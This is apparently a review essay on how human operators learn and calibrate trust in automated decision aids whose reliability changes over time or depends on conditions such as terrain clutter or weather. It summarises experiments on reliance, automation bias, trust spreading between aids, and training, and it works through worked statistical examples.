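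Three other models rely on samples from memory. In one, a person recalls a single past outcome, more likely a recent one, and judges the aid by that alone. In another, she uses either the latest outcome or the average of all of them. In the third, contingent sampling, she recalls what happened after earlier runs of right and wrong answers that matched the latest run. This model did very badly. An error made the next answer more likely to be right, so someone who had learned from such runs would have raised her estimate after an error, but students lowered theirs.

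### Which model fits best

Strickland and colleagues compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-speed rule had the best total score in seven of the eight groups and came second in the other because of one student with unusual answers. The ordinary delta rule came second in five groups. In the two-speed model, the average slow learning rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 across the groups, and the average fast rate from 0.11 to 0.44. At a rate of 0.01, an outcome's weight halves after about 70 further cases.

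A good total score doesn't mean that everyone learned in the same way. One model was clearly better than the rest for 83% of the students, and these divided as follows:

| Aid's reliability over time | Two-speed rule | Delta rule | "If it ain't broke" | Other learning models | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, then 75% | 42% | 15% | 9% | 12% | 21% |
| 60%, then 75% | 37% | 15% | 19% | 0% | 30% |
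| Alternating, 95% first | 37% | 11% | 37% | 7% | 7% |
| Alternating, 55% first | 22% | 17% | 13% | 30% | 17% |
| 75% throughout | 26% | 9% | 4% | 47% | 13% |
| 90%, 30%, then 90% | 17% | 22% | 17% | 39% | 4% |
| 90%, 50%, then 90% | 48% | 13% | 9% | 4% | 26% |
| 90%, 70%, then 90% | 21% | 5% | 11% | 16% | 47% |

Each row covers only about 25 people, so the smaller differences mean little. The paper's text gives a range of 7% to 47% for the share of these students for whom the no-learning model was best, but its table also includes 4% for the largest drop, probably one person. The 47% is less alarming than it looks because those students had read that the aid was 90% reliable, which was true for 120 of the 160 vessels, so anyone who kept answering 90% would have been right most of the time. Some students may also not have been trying to learn.

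How the estimates were collected may have influenced which model did best. The slider returned to 50% before each estimate, so students had to move it whether or not they had changed their minds. In the experiments that led Gallistel and colleagues to their model, the slider stayed at the person's last answer. This made small revisions hardly worth the effort and may have produced some of the sudden steps. Experience could also matter, since people in those experiments often saw thousands of cases. Strickland and colleagues suggest that expert operators, who are surer of their estimates, might revise them only when something notable happens.

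### Variable reliability and vigilance

Students in the vessel experiments had no other tasks. Busier operators may stop tracking an aid's performance and fall back on what they already believe about it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, showed how much other work can affect people's supervision of automation. In their two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They had to keep a moving target centred and manage fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they also had to catch any that the routine missed.

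Reliability in this study meant the share of malfunctions that the routine detected. Over four 30-minute sessions, it stayed low, stayed high, or alternated between the two every 10 minutes. Participants caught 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied but only 33% when it was constant, a difference that appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so those who missed failures while also doing other tasks were probably looking elsewhere.

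The detection rates do not show that people learned when the routine was good and when it was poor. Someone who noticed that the routine was erratic, and so checked the gauges more often throughout, would also catch more failures, even without knowing when checking was most useful. Showing that people learned this would require evidence that they checked more in the poor 10-minute periods and less in the good ones. Checking this way would also save effort, since the monitoring was automated to free people for the other two tasks.

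### When reliance changes but trust does not

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured reliance and trust separately as an aid slowly improved or declined. They analysed data from 80 people recruited online. Each person judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, which were mixed in a ratio of 51 to 49. They answered, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half, in steps of 10 points with 50 images at each step.

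Every ten images, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system". These ratings did not differ significantly between the groups or change significantly over time. But reliance, measured as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer, did follow the aid's reliability. It rose by about 2 points per step in the improving group and fell by about 3 points per step in the declining group. The difference between these trends was significant, although neither trend was significant on its own.

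People's final accuracy tracked reliability much more strongly, but this is weak evidence that they adjusted their reliance. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time alone and switches in 40% of disagreements, whatever the aid's reliability. If her errors and the aid's are unrelated, her final accuracy will be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × the aid's reliability. It will therefore be 62% with the 50% aid and 82% with the perfect one, without any change in her behaviour.

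Even the modest change in switching may not reflect learning. A perfect aid disagrees with a person only when she is wrong, which is likely to be on images where she was guessing. An aid that is right half the time will also contradict many answers she was sure of. She would therefore switch more often with the better aid just because she was less sure of the answers it contradicted. Participants also got no feedback on whether they or the aid were right, which would make reliability hard to learn and may explain why trust stayed flat.

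Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues used a similar colour task and the same range of reliability in an earlier experiment, *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. Trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid was getting better, though that group's performance still improved over time. Holland and colleagues point out that this improvement suggests people were using the aid on at least some trials, but the earlier study did not measure reliance directly.

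### Noticing an unannounced decline

An aid's reliability can also drop by a few percentage points without warning, and the user must then decide whether some extra errors mean it has got worse. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how large the drop must be before people report it. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid's help. In each of 12 scenarios, participants first learned the aid's normal reliability, either 75% or 90%, over 60 to 100 cases. Over the next 100 cases, its reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked the aid's answers and pressed a "Failure" button if they judged it had got worse.

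The researchers estimated how many points of reliability an aid had to lose for the chance of a report to reach 50%. After 60 cases, the figure was 6.4 points for an aid that started at 75% and 7.1 points for one that started at 90%. After 100 cases, the figures were 2.5 and 4.6 points. Their figures for 20 cases, 18.2 and 15.7 points, are extrapolations, since no aid in the experiment lost more than 10 points.

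By the end, then, the better aid had to lose more before people reported it. Tan and colleagues suggest that its good record led participants to put early errors down to chance. That may be so, but people working with the 75% aid were also quicker to report failures that had not happened. For a typical participant, the fitted curves imply the following chances of a report within 100 cases:

| Loss of reliability | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
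|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People were therefore better at telling a real decline from no decline when the aid had started at 90%. This may be largely because a 10-point loss doubles a 90% aid's errors, from 10 in 100 to 20, but raises a 75% aid's errors only from 25 to 35, which is easier to mistake for bad luck.

Participants knew that a decline was possible and had a button for reporting it, so operators who aren't looking for a decline would probably need stronger evidence to notice one. But the example detector's 30-point drop in clutter is far larger than the drop in any aid these participants used, so its operator would probably notice the extra mistakes within a few dozen scenes, even if she didn't connect them with the trees.

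## Why a separate reliability for each condition is harder to learn

An operator can learn the example detector's average reliability by pooling all its answers. To learn that it is right in 95% of open scenes and 65% of cluttered ones, she must be able to tell which kind of scene she is looking at and suspect that the difference matters. She must also find out whether the detector was right, see enough scenes of both kinds, and keep a separate record for each. People can sometimes manage without meeting one of these requirements, but usually with some drawback.

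### Seeing the condition

Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, studied an aid whose errors depended on a condition that some users could not see. The 180 online participants looked at six charts of a space probe's proposed path down to Mars, showing things like speed and heating, and chose to land or abort. An "AI Mission Computer" then gave its own answer, and participants made a final decision. The computer was right 60% of the time and failed in specific weather conditions, apparently without any warning to participants. Only some groups saw screens describing the weather before the charts.

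People who saw neither the weather nor an explanation of the computer's answer made the right final decision about 70% of the time. Those who saw either or both were right about 80% of the time. Srivastava and Feigh report that people who saw the weather were less likely to over-rely on the computer and better at identifying the conditions in which it went wrong.

But besides seeing the weather, those people had to judge in every round whether conditions were risky, which is a fairly strong hint that conditions matter. The researchers also took two of the four groups from earlier experiments, so some of the gap could reflect differences in who took part. People who saw explanations but no weather did just as well overall. They could reject bad advice by reading the charts, without knowing what caused it, but they could not see a dust storm coming and expect the next answer to be poor.

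### Suspecting that it matters

A scene has many features besides its trees, such as the time of day, the season and the camera angle. If an operator checks ten features unrelated to the detector's errors, and each has a 5% chance of looking important by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. If she instead compares weekdays with weekends, which is also irrelevant, she will find that the detector's reliability on the grassland is 89% on both, and may conclude that it is equally good everywhere.

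Drivers do form theories of this kind. In interviews for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), people with semi-autonomous cars said they were comfortable with the autopilot on familiar, monotonous highway commutes. One said that "now you can sing and dance and eat dinner in there", as long as you hold the wheel and watch the road. Another did not trust it near a crowded boardwalk, where people constantly crossed the street.

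These theories sound sensible, but interviews cannot show whether they are correct or where they came from. A driver may distrust the autopilot near crowds because it has made mistakes there, or because he finds driving near crowds hard himself. The second reason would mislead him in situations that are hard for him but not for the autopilot, or the reverse. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* also points out that drivers don't share their theories, so nobody pools the experience.

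A good prior theory can save a lot of learning. Suppose an operator expects the detector to be right in 70% of cluttered scenes, as firmly as if she had already seen it get 7 of 10 right. She starts only 5 points above the true figure of 65%. But suppose she believes the same about dark scenes, and the detector is a radar that is right 95% of the time at night. After 20 night scenes with 19 correct answers, her estimate will have risen only to 26/30, or 87%. If she has stopped consulting the detector at night, her estimate won't rise at all.

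### Finding out whether the aid was right

Students in the vessel experiments saw the correct answer every time. An operator in the field may learn the correct answer only when she acts on the detector's report, so the accuracy she observes depends on which reports she checks. The two detectors described earlier are each right in 65% of cluttered scenes, but one makes mostly misses and the other mostly false alarms. If she investigates only the reported targets, she will see the false alarms but not the misses, and the first detector will appear to be right 80% of the time and the second 60%.

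She might instead score the detector's choice between "target" and "no target" against her own, which is right in 85% of open scenes and 75% of cluttered ones. If her errors are unrelated to the detector's, she and the detector will agree in about 82% of open scenes and 58% of cluttered ones. She will notice that the detector does worse in cluttered scenes, but she will underrate it in both, particularly in open scenes, where she should be relying on it.

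The problem is worse if the trees cause the operator and the detector to make errors in the same scenes. They could then agree in as many as 90% of cluttered scenes, which would make clutter look like the detector's better condition. Participants in the Mars experiment had to judge the computer in much the same way, by whether it agreed with them, because they got feedback in six practice rounds but none in the ten that counted. Their charts made many of the errors visible, but an operator looking into dense trees has less evidence to judge by.

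Feedback does not guarantee learning either. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people used an aid whose reliability changed over the session and found out immediately how well they had done. Their performance followed the later changes in reliability, but their trust did not and depended on the reliability they met first. The feedback was about their own aided answers, so they had to work out what it implied about the aid, which someone thinking mainly about their own score may not do.

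### Meeting enough cases

How many scenes does the operator need? A standard approximation for telling two success rates apart is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two reliabilities, and n is the number of cases she needs in each condition, counting only those where she learns whether the aid was right. The 7.85 comes from the usual statistical standards of a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

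For reliabilities of 95% and 65%, the formula gives about 24 cases per condition. On the grassland, where a fifth of scenes are cluttered, she would need about 120 scenes to meet 24 cluttered ones. If the detector were right in 85% of cluttered scenes, a difference that could still matter, she would need roughly 140 cases per condition, or 700 scenes. These totals are approximate and slightly too high, because she would meet far more open scenes than she needs. Allowing for the extra open scenes lowers them to around 105 and 550.

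Once she knows that the detector is less accurate in clutter, she still has to learn whether it is less accurate there than she is before she can decide whether to rely on it. In clutter, the detector is right 65% of the time and she is right 75% of the time. By the same standards, detecting this difference takes about 160 cluttered scenes, or 800 scenes on the grassland, even if she knows her own accuracy exactly.

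An operator in a vehicle doesn't run a significance test, and she has to decide how to act in the meantime. If she goes with her best guess, her tally after ten cluttered scenes will be on the correct side of 75% about 74% of the time. That is a decent result from 50 scenes of grassland, but about one operator in four would draw the wrong conclusion and might then stick to it.

Experiments often give participants fewer cases than this. The Mars computer failed in four of the ten rounds that counted. The soldier-spotting experiment that used slides of Fort Sill was longer. According to *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, its 91 students viewed 226 slides, and an aid that is right 90% of the time would make about 23 errors on that many. Even if all those errors had involved the best-hidden soldiers, a student would have had few to learn from, and there would have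 been fewer still for each degree of camouflage if the errors were spread across all of them.

Misuse was more common than disuse in that experiment, however reliable the aid was. This suggests that students did not become nearly wary enough of the worst aid, although those measures are crude. It does not show whether any students trusted the aid less on slides where a soldier would be hard to see.

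### One running estimate

Suppose the operator has enough feedback but keeps a single estimate of the detector's reliability, which she updates by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.03. Her estimate has settled at 89% on the grassland when she drives into a wood. The table shows what her estimate would be, on average, as she passed through 40 cluttered scenes and then returned to open ground.

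| Point on the route | Detector's true reliability | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the wood | 65% | 89% |
| After 20 cluttered scenes | 65% | 78% |
| After 40 cluttered scenes | 65% | 72% |
| Leaving the wood | 95% | 72% |
| After 20 open scenes | 95% | 83% |
| After 40 open scenes | 95% | 88% |

For nearly 30 scenes in the wood, her estimate of the detector's reliability stays above her own accuracy of 75%, so she keeps accepting answers she should overrule. She may have left the wood by the time she is suspicious enough. In the open, she then spends a long time ignoring a detector that is more accurate than she is, until her estimate rises back above 85%.

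If open and cluttered scenes alternate irregularly, the lag is no longer noticeable. Her estimate stays within about 4 points of 89%, and she has no reason to think it is wrong.

A faster learning rate would shorten the lag but bring back the overreaction to single errors. The two-speed rule, which fitted the vessel students best, would not help much either. The detector's average drop on entering the wood is 24 points, less than the 30-point threshold fitted to the group whose aid alternated between 95% and 55%, so she would switch to her fast estimate only after a cluster of errors and would have to start again at the next wood.

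Two separate estimates would solve this, though they would not make her learn faster. If she began with 89% for both kinds of scene, she would still need 20 cluttered scenes to bring the clutter estimate down to 78%, and on the grassland it would take about 100 scenes to see that many. But the estimate would still be 78% when she reached the next wood, and the cluttered scenes would not have lowered her estimate for open country.

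### Telling the aid's own answers apart

In a 2002 experiment, participants did not adjust to differences in an aid's reliability, even though the condition it depended on, the aid's own answer, should have been easy to see. The aid was always right when it answered "absent" and right 67% of the time when it answered "present". People working without the aid did better than those who had it.

That result is discouraging, because the aid could have helped. Suppose half of 100 scenes contain a target. An aid with those properties would answer "present" 75 times, 25 of them wrongly, and "absent" 25 times, always correctly. A user who accepted every answer would be right in 75 scenes. If she could judge 85% of scenes correctly by herself, she would do better to accept every "absent" and judge the other 75 scenes herself. She would then be right in about 89 scenes, assuming that those 75 are no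 harder than average. To discover this strategy, she would have had to notice that the aid had never been wrong when it answered "absent".

People can also come to treat an alarm and a silence differently. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (Sanchez, 2006), people steered a simulated agricultural vehicle while an imperfect system warned them of possible collisions. How they came to rely on the system depended on whether its errors were misses or false alarms, and these patterns of reliance differed between times when the alarm was sounding and times when it was silent. Older adults also adjusted their behaviour, but they took longer. Recent errors lowered people's trust and their estimates of reliability, much as in the vessel experiments.

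Drivers experience the two kinds of error differently, which may matter. A false alarm interrupts a driver needlessly, while a miss may end in a collision, but an incorrect "present" on a screen looks much like an incorrect "absent".

Ideally, the target detector's operator would use both the detector's answer and the terrain to judge how far to trust a report, which gives her four reliabilities to learn. In clutter, the version that makes mostly false alarms is right in 60% of its "target" reports and 80% of its "no target" reports. In the open, both kinds of report are nearly always right. Only 5% of grassland scenes would be cluttered and get a "no target" report, so she would need 480 scenes to see two dozen of these cases.

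Psychologists have long studied tasks like this, which they call multiple-cue probability learning. People see several unreliable cues, predict an outcome, and then find out what happened. They generally do better when each cue makes the outcome more or less likely than when the meaning of one cue depends on another. Conditional reliability is the harder kind, because the trees affect how reliable the detector's answer is but don't directly indicate whether a target is there.

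Learning from outcomes is also difficult because a correct rule sometimes fails. An operator who rightly trusts the detector in the open will still see it make a mistake in one scene out of 20, and may abandon the rule. However, the connection between trees and errors should be easier to find than one involving the arbitrary symbols often used as cues in laboratories, because most people can think of a reason why trees would cause trouble. Such reasoning could equally support a wrong theory.

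### Trust that spreads between aids

If people struggle to track the reliability of two aids separately, they may struggle even more to do so for two conditions of a single aid. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, use the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with "component-specific trust" loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with "system-wide trust" also loses trust in the car's other automated subsystems. Lopez et al. describe it as unresolved which kind of trust people have.

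Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to track a moving target and monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that an aid in this work could be 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and that an unreliable aid reduced people's trust in the reliable one.

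Half the aids in that set-up could be faulty, and people also had the tracking task to do, so treating the pair as one unit might have been a reasonable way to save effort. Later experiments weaken this explanation. Rice and Geels got similar results with four gauges, only one of which had an imperfect aid, and no second task. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight gauges, only one of which could have an unreliable aid. That aid still affected people's trust in the others, and more so when it gave false alarms than when it missed failures.

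Rice and colleagues ran two surveys in which some people read about an automation failure. In one, 94 people imagined a flight, and some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. In the other, 120 people imagined a rental car, and some read that the low-fuel light had come on when the tank was almost full. People who read about a failure gave lower trust ratings across a set of five devices, such as the plane's autopilot and landing gear or the car's brakes and power steering. Those who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in the other devices too.

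This is weaker evidence than the gauge experiments. The main comparison pools the failed device with the four others, so it doesn't show by itself how far the loss of trust spread to the other four. People also knew nothing else about the plane, so if its oxygen masks dropped for no reason, they could reasonably doubt that the rest of it was well maintained.

Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, found much less spreading in a larger experiment. Her 329 participants watched two video feeds, supposedly from search-and-rescue vehicles in an office building after a terrorist attack. They had to say whether each clip showed a terrorist, a civilian, a bomb or an empty room. Each feed came with advice from a "teammate" that was right either 75% or 95% of the time, and nobody told them which. They saw 60 clips on each feed over about ten minutes.

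| Teammate's reliability | Trust (9-point scale) | Agreement with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, beside another 75% | 5.6 | 77% |
| 75%, beside a 95% | 6.0 | 77% |
| 95%, beside a 75% | 6.8 | 83% |
| 95%, beside another 95% | 7.1 | 85% |

People with one teammate of each kind told them apart in both trust and agreement. The difference in their trust was a little over half the difference between people with two good teammates and people with two poor ones. The better teammate's company significantly raised trust in the worse one, while the worse one's company significantly reduced agreement with the better one, by 2 points. (Agreement is the less convincing measure, since someone who ignored all the advice would still agree more often with the better adviser.)

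Ross also varied whether people believed their teammates were robots of the same type, robots of different types, or humans. She expected trust to spread most between robots of the same type, the arrangement most like a single aid in two conditions. Trust shifted least there, by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for robots of different types and 0.47 for humans. But the figure for humans doesn't really measure spreading. It looks more like contrast, because people rated the good human teammate higher beside a poor one than beside another good one.

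These experiments only make it plausible that trust spreads between conditions, and how far they apply to open and cluttered scenes is debatable. Participants in Ross's experiment could always see which teammate was speaking, and had a picture of it beside each recommendation, whereas scenes don't come labelled as open or cluttered. A single detector also gives people a good reason to let trust spread, because its successes and failures come from the same machine. However, it is easier to explain why one detector would do badly among trees than why one of two identical robots would be worse than the other.

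### Drivers and changing situations

A study of drivers seems more encouraging. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) showed 42 students videos of an automated car meeting hazards such as a broken-down truck or a pedestrian in the road. Each student took part in three sessions. A session began with ten videos in which the car always coped for one group and always failed for the other. Then came 20 more, in which the car failed one, four or six times. Each video paused before the car reacted, and students said whether they would take over. They then saw what happened, could change their answer, and rated their trust in the car in that situation.

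In every group, students' ratings quickly came into line with the car's accuracy in each session. This may show less learning than it appears to, because students gave each rating just after watching the car succeed or crash. A student who learned nothing and always gave 6 out of 7 after a success and 2 after a crash would average 5.8 in a session with one failure, 5.2 with four and 4.8 with six, so her average would still follow the car's accuracy. Students' answers about taking over, which they gave before seeing the outcome, still reflected whether the session had opened with successes or failures.

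Accuracy in this study varied between sessions, so the students' task was closer to following one changing level of accuracy than to learning two separate levels. Weather in the videos could also have served as a condition. Ayoub and colleagues added fog or snow to the failures to make them realistic, then put bad weather in three of the successes so that the weather wouldn't reveal whether the car would fail. They also told students that the car could fail in any weather.

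The precaution may not have been enough. If all the failures happened in bad weather, and the three bad-weather successes were all in the session with six failures, then in that session the car succeeded in 3 of 9 bad-weather videos and in all 11 others. Comparing how often students chose to take over in fog and in clear weather would show whether they had noticed this difference.

An experiment on the example detector's problem would make an aid less reliable in some terrain without telling users, and track their estimates of its reliability for each kind of terrain separately. Experiments that do this with either terrain or clutter are hard to find, although one may well exist. The Mars experiment is similar because its aid failed in particular weather, but its ten rounds without feedback gave people little chance to build up a record of how the aid performed in each condition.

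In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) made a simulated self-driving car less reliable in fog and snow. Online participants watched it approach ten intersections, where it either slowed smoothly or braked late and hard near the stop line, and rated their trust after each one. The car braked late at either none or two of the intersections in clear weather, and at either two or four in poor visibility. Trust typically fell sharply after the first late stop and then recovered slowly. But each participant saw only one drive in one kind of weather, so none of them could learn that the car's reliability depended on the weather.

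## Telling operators where the aid fails

Someone who has tested the detector can tell the operator that it does badly among trees. The operator then doesn't have to suspect this herself or work through 120 grassland scenes to confirm it.

The Bayesian formula described earlier can give a rough estimate of how much this could help. Suppose she hears that the detector is right in 65% of cluttered scenes, and gives this as much weight as having seen 20 such scenes herself, with the detector right in 13. After her first ten cluttered scenes, she will wrongly rate the detector above her own accuracy of 75% only if it got all ten right, which has about a 1% chance. If she judged by those ten scenes alone, the chance of that mistake would be 26%.

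The drawback is that she would be slow to unlearn outdated information. If a software update raised the detector's accuracy in clutter to 90%, her estimate would typically pass 75% only after about 14 more cluttered scenes, which would take about 70 scenes in total on the grassland. Even this assumes she keeps track of answers she has stopped using.

The operator must also notice that a scene is cluttered, perhaps while driving or talking on the radio, and then interpret the detector's output differently. If a condition stays the same for a whole mission, she can sometimes learn of it in a briefing instead. For example, a commander can warn soldiers that an allied unit without transponders has just arrived, so "unknown" is now weaker evidence of an enemy.

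People don't easily match their attention to reliability. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants monitored automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Eye tracking showed that they looked at all three about equally, although the worst display was wrong six times as often as the best. They also caught failures about equally well at each level of reliability. They caught fewer failures when they were busier, and overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

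People may have looked at the displays equally because they had not worked out which was worst, or because they knew and did not act on it. Comparing the eye movements of informed and uninformed people would help to show which explanation is right. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) studied failure detection and scanning with automation whose reliability depended on context.

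### Controllers who knew when their tool would do worse

Before Masalonis's air traffic simulation, one group of controllers received a little training, in which they learned that their conflict detector would do worse in the Free Flight scenarios. As he had predicted, these controllers trusted it less in Free Flight. They reported more of the real conflicts but also more false ones, and they performed no better overall than the controllers without the training.

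Masalonis calls this a bias shift, meaning the trained controllers became more willing to report a conflict without becoming better at telling real conflicts from false ones. Suppose a controller assesses 100 pairs of aircraft that are on course to conflict and 100 that are not. At first she reports 70 real conflicts and 20 false ones. After a warning about her tool, she reports 80 real and 30 false, so she is right about 150 of the 200 pairs both times.

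Such a shift could still be useful. Missing a conflict usually does far more harm than reporting a false one, so the training may have made the controllers safer without improving their overall performance. The shift would be less impressive if they also reported more conflicts in normal traffic, where the tool was very reliable, because that would suggest they took the information as a general reminder to be careful.

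The trained controllers also said that they accepted the tool's judgements without question more often, which Masalonis considers appropriate in general. Learning about a weakness may have made them more accepting because it implied that the tool was sound elsewhere. Controllers who expect errors in Free Flight can limit their doubts to it, when they might otherwise doubt every answer after seeing occasional errors they can't explain. However, the finding comes from a new questionnaire about how people used information, not from a record of their decisions.

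Controllers who trusted the tool more were also more likely to accept its judgements unquestioningly, but only in the untrained group. The trained controllers may have had a better basis for their decisions than a general feeling about the tool, though the relationship could also have failed to appear in their group by chance.

Lower trust might not have led to better performance for at least two reasons. The trained controllers had just heard that the tool would do worse in Free Flight, so their trust ratings may partly have repeated what they had been told. Aircraft that leave their flight plans are probably also harder for people to predict. If the tool was still more accurate than the controllers in Free Flight, they were right to keep using it while trusting it less.

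### An experiment with 16 volunteers

Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, tried similar training on a different task. Their 16 volunteers came from a technical centre of the US Federal Aviation Administration and had no experience of managing traffic flow. In each of ten scenarios, they had four minutes to send five flights around severe weather, choosing from six open routes for each flight. Routes with better weather, less congestion and less delay scored more points. Looking up a route's details took three seconds, which discouraged people from checking every route. The volunteers also had to report crowded airspace and deal with messages, and half the scenarios had two and a half times as many of these interruptions as the other half.

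In eight of the scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three. When the tool was reliable, its single recommendation was the best available route for four of the five flights and the second best for the other. When it was unreliable, its single recommendation was the second or third best.

The tool had two algorithms. Algorithm X was reliable for eastbound flights and unreliable for westbound ones, and Algorithm Y was the reverse. Users had to know both the algorithm and the direction to predict whether the tool would be reliable, which made the rule hard to learn from outcomes.

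All 16 volunteers were told that the tool's reliability would vary between scenarios. Eight also received a reference card and saw three extra slides that gave the rule and background on how each algorithm was developed. So the experiment compares a general warning with one that names the condition.

The rule clearly affected what people said about the tool. On a ten-point scale, the trained group rated its performance at 4.0 in unreliable scenarios and 7.2 in reliable ones, while the other group gave it 4.8 and 5.5. Trained volunteers also said they relied on it more when it was reliable. The others reported relying on it about equally in both kinds of scenario, even though feedback after every scenario showed them how good its recommendations had been.

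With the tool, the trained group scored significantly higher when workload was high, but the groups did equally well when workload was low. They also did equally well without the tool. Averaged over both levels of workload, the trained group's advantage was not significant (p = 0.089).

Knowing where an aid fails might matter more to busy people. In 100 grassland scenes, for example, the target detector makes about 11 errors, 7 of them in the 20 cluttered scenes. Suppose the operator has time to examine only 20 scenes but catches every error in those she examines. If she picks them at random, she will catch about 2 errors. If she knows about the trees and examines the cluttered scenes, she will catch 7. With time to examine all 100 scenes, she would catch every error whether or not she knew about the trees.

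This explanation fits the scores, but Woroch and colleagues did not report how many routes people looked up or how often they chose a recommended one. The trained group's advantage also did not differ significantly between the reliable and unreliable scenarios, so it is unclear whether trained volunteers gained by accepting good recommendations quickly, by rejecting poor ones, or both.

The small sample is a more serious problem. With eight people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, which is a very large effect for a few slides of training. It would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about 15% of the time. The equal scores at low workload are therefore weak evidence that training made no difference there.

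The advantage at high workload is about 1.5 standard deviations, but this is probably an overestimate, because with so few people any difference smaller than about 1.1 standard deviations would not have been significant. The evidence that training mattered more at high workload is fairly strong by itself (p = 0.003), but the result would only just remain significant after correction for the 15 effects tested on the scores.

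As in the earlier experiment with controllers, the trained group viewed the tool more favourably overall. At the end, they rated its performance at 7.1, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and said they were more likely to use its suggestions (6.6 against 4.8). They also trusted it more (6.3 against 4.9), though this difference was not significant. Both experiments suggest that telling people about an aid's weakness needn't put them off it, and may make them more willing to use it.

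### Can training prevent automation bias?

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which is poor monitoring of automation when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias is related, and leads people to follow an aid's wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the aid did not report it. The review concludes that this bias affects both novices and experts, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

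The two aviation experiments don't contradict this. Masalonis found no overall improvement in performance, and the trained controllers were more ready to accept the tool's judgements, which could even have made automation bias worse when the tool was wrong. Woroch and colleagues found a benefit, but they measured route scores, not how often people followed bad advice. Training could also reduce a bias without preventing it.

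How well training works may depend on what it asks people to do. A busy operator doesn't have enough attention to verify every answer. But if she is told that the detector is poor among trees, she can check less in the open and use the time she saves on cluttered scenes. The review treats attention as central to both complacency and bias, so it is reasonable to expect that telling operators where the detector is poor will work better than telling them to verify everything.

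But the volunteers in the rerouting experiment had an easier task than most operators would. They saw the algorithm and the direction of flight before each scenario began, and neither changed during it, so they could decide how far to rely on the tool before they became busy. An operator who passes in and out of woodland has to keep making that decision while she works. A harder test would change the condition from flight to flight and make volunteers spot it on the map, to see whether the benefit at high workload remained.

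### What to put in a briefing

A general warning that an aid makes mistakes can lower people's trust without helping them see where to lower it. Suppose such a warning reduces the operator's estimate of the detector's reliability from 89% to 74% in every scene. Her own accuracy is slightly higher than 74% even in clutter, so she may ignore the detector everywhere. She would then do worse on the grassland than if she had never heard the warning and had accepted every answer.

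Naming the condition solves that problem but doesn't tell her how much worse the detector is, and she could easily take "worse among trees" to mean "useless among trees". If she then relies on her own judgement in clutter, she will do well, but only because she happens to be more accurate than the detector there. If she were right in only 60% of cluttered scenes, doing this would leave her right in 88% of grassland scenes, slightly fewer than if she had accepted every answer.

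A reliability figure for each condition would let her make the comparison properly, provided she also knew her own accuracy. But people can misuse such figures. Woroch and colleagues left them out of their training because of a 2002 experiment by Wiegmann, in which some participants tried to agree with an aid about as often as it was said to be right. If an aid is right 80% of the time in a two-way choice, and a person accepts 80% of its answers at random, she will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If she accepted every answer, she would be right 80% of the time.

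Separate figures wouldn't protect her from this mistake. The table shows what would happen on the grassland if she responded to each kind of briefing as described.

| What she hears | What she does | Correct on the grassland |
|---|---|---|
| "The detector makes mistakes" | Ignores it everywhere | 83% |
| "It is worse among trees" | Uses it in the open and herself in clutter | 91% |
| "95% in the open, 65% among trees" | Uses it in the open and herself in clutter | 91% |
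| "95% in the open, 65% among trees" | Accepts 95% of its answers in the open and 65% among trees, at random | 83% |

It would therefore make sense to give operators an instruction along with the figures, such as "accept its answers in the open, but decide for yourself among trees". The instruction would have to suit the user, because a novice who is less accurate than the detector in clutter should still accept its answers there. Each figure is also an average, so a detector that is right in 65% of cluttered scenes might be right in 75% of those with a single line of trees and 55% of those with scattered trees.

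Practice can teach things that are hard to put into words, such as what counts as a cluttered scene, what the detector's errors look like and how well the operator does unaided. It can also be much quicker than ordinary experience, because a trainer chooses the scenes and knows the right answers. The operator needs 24 cases of each kind, which would take 48 scenes in training instead of about 120.

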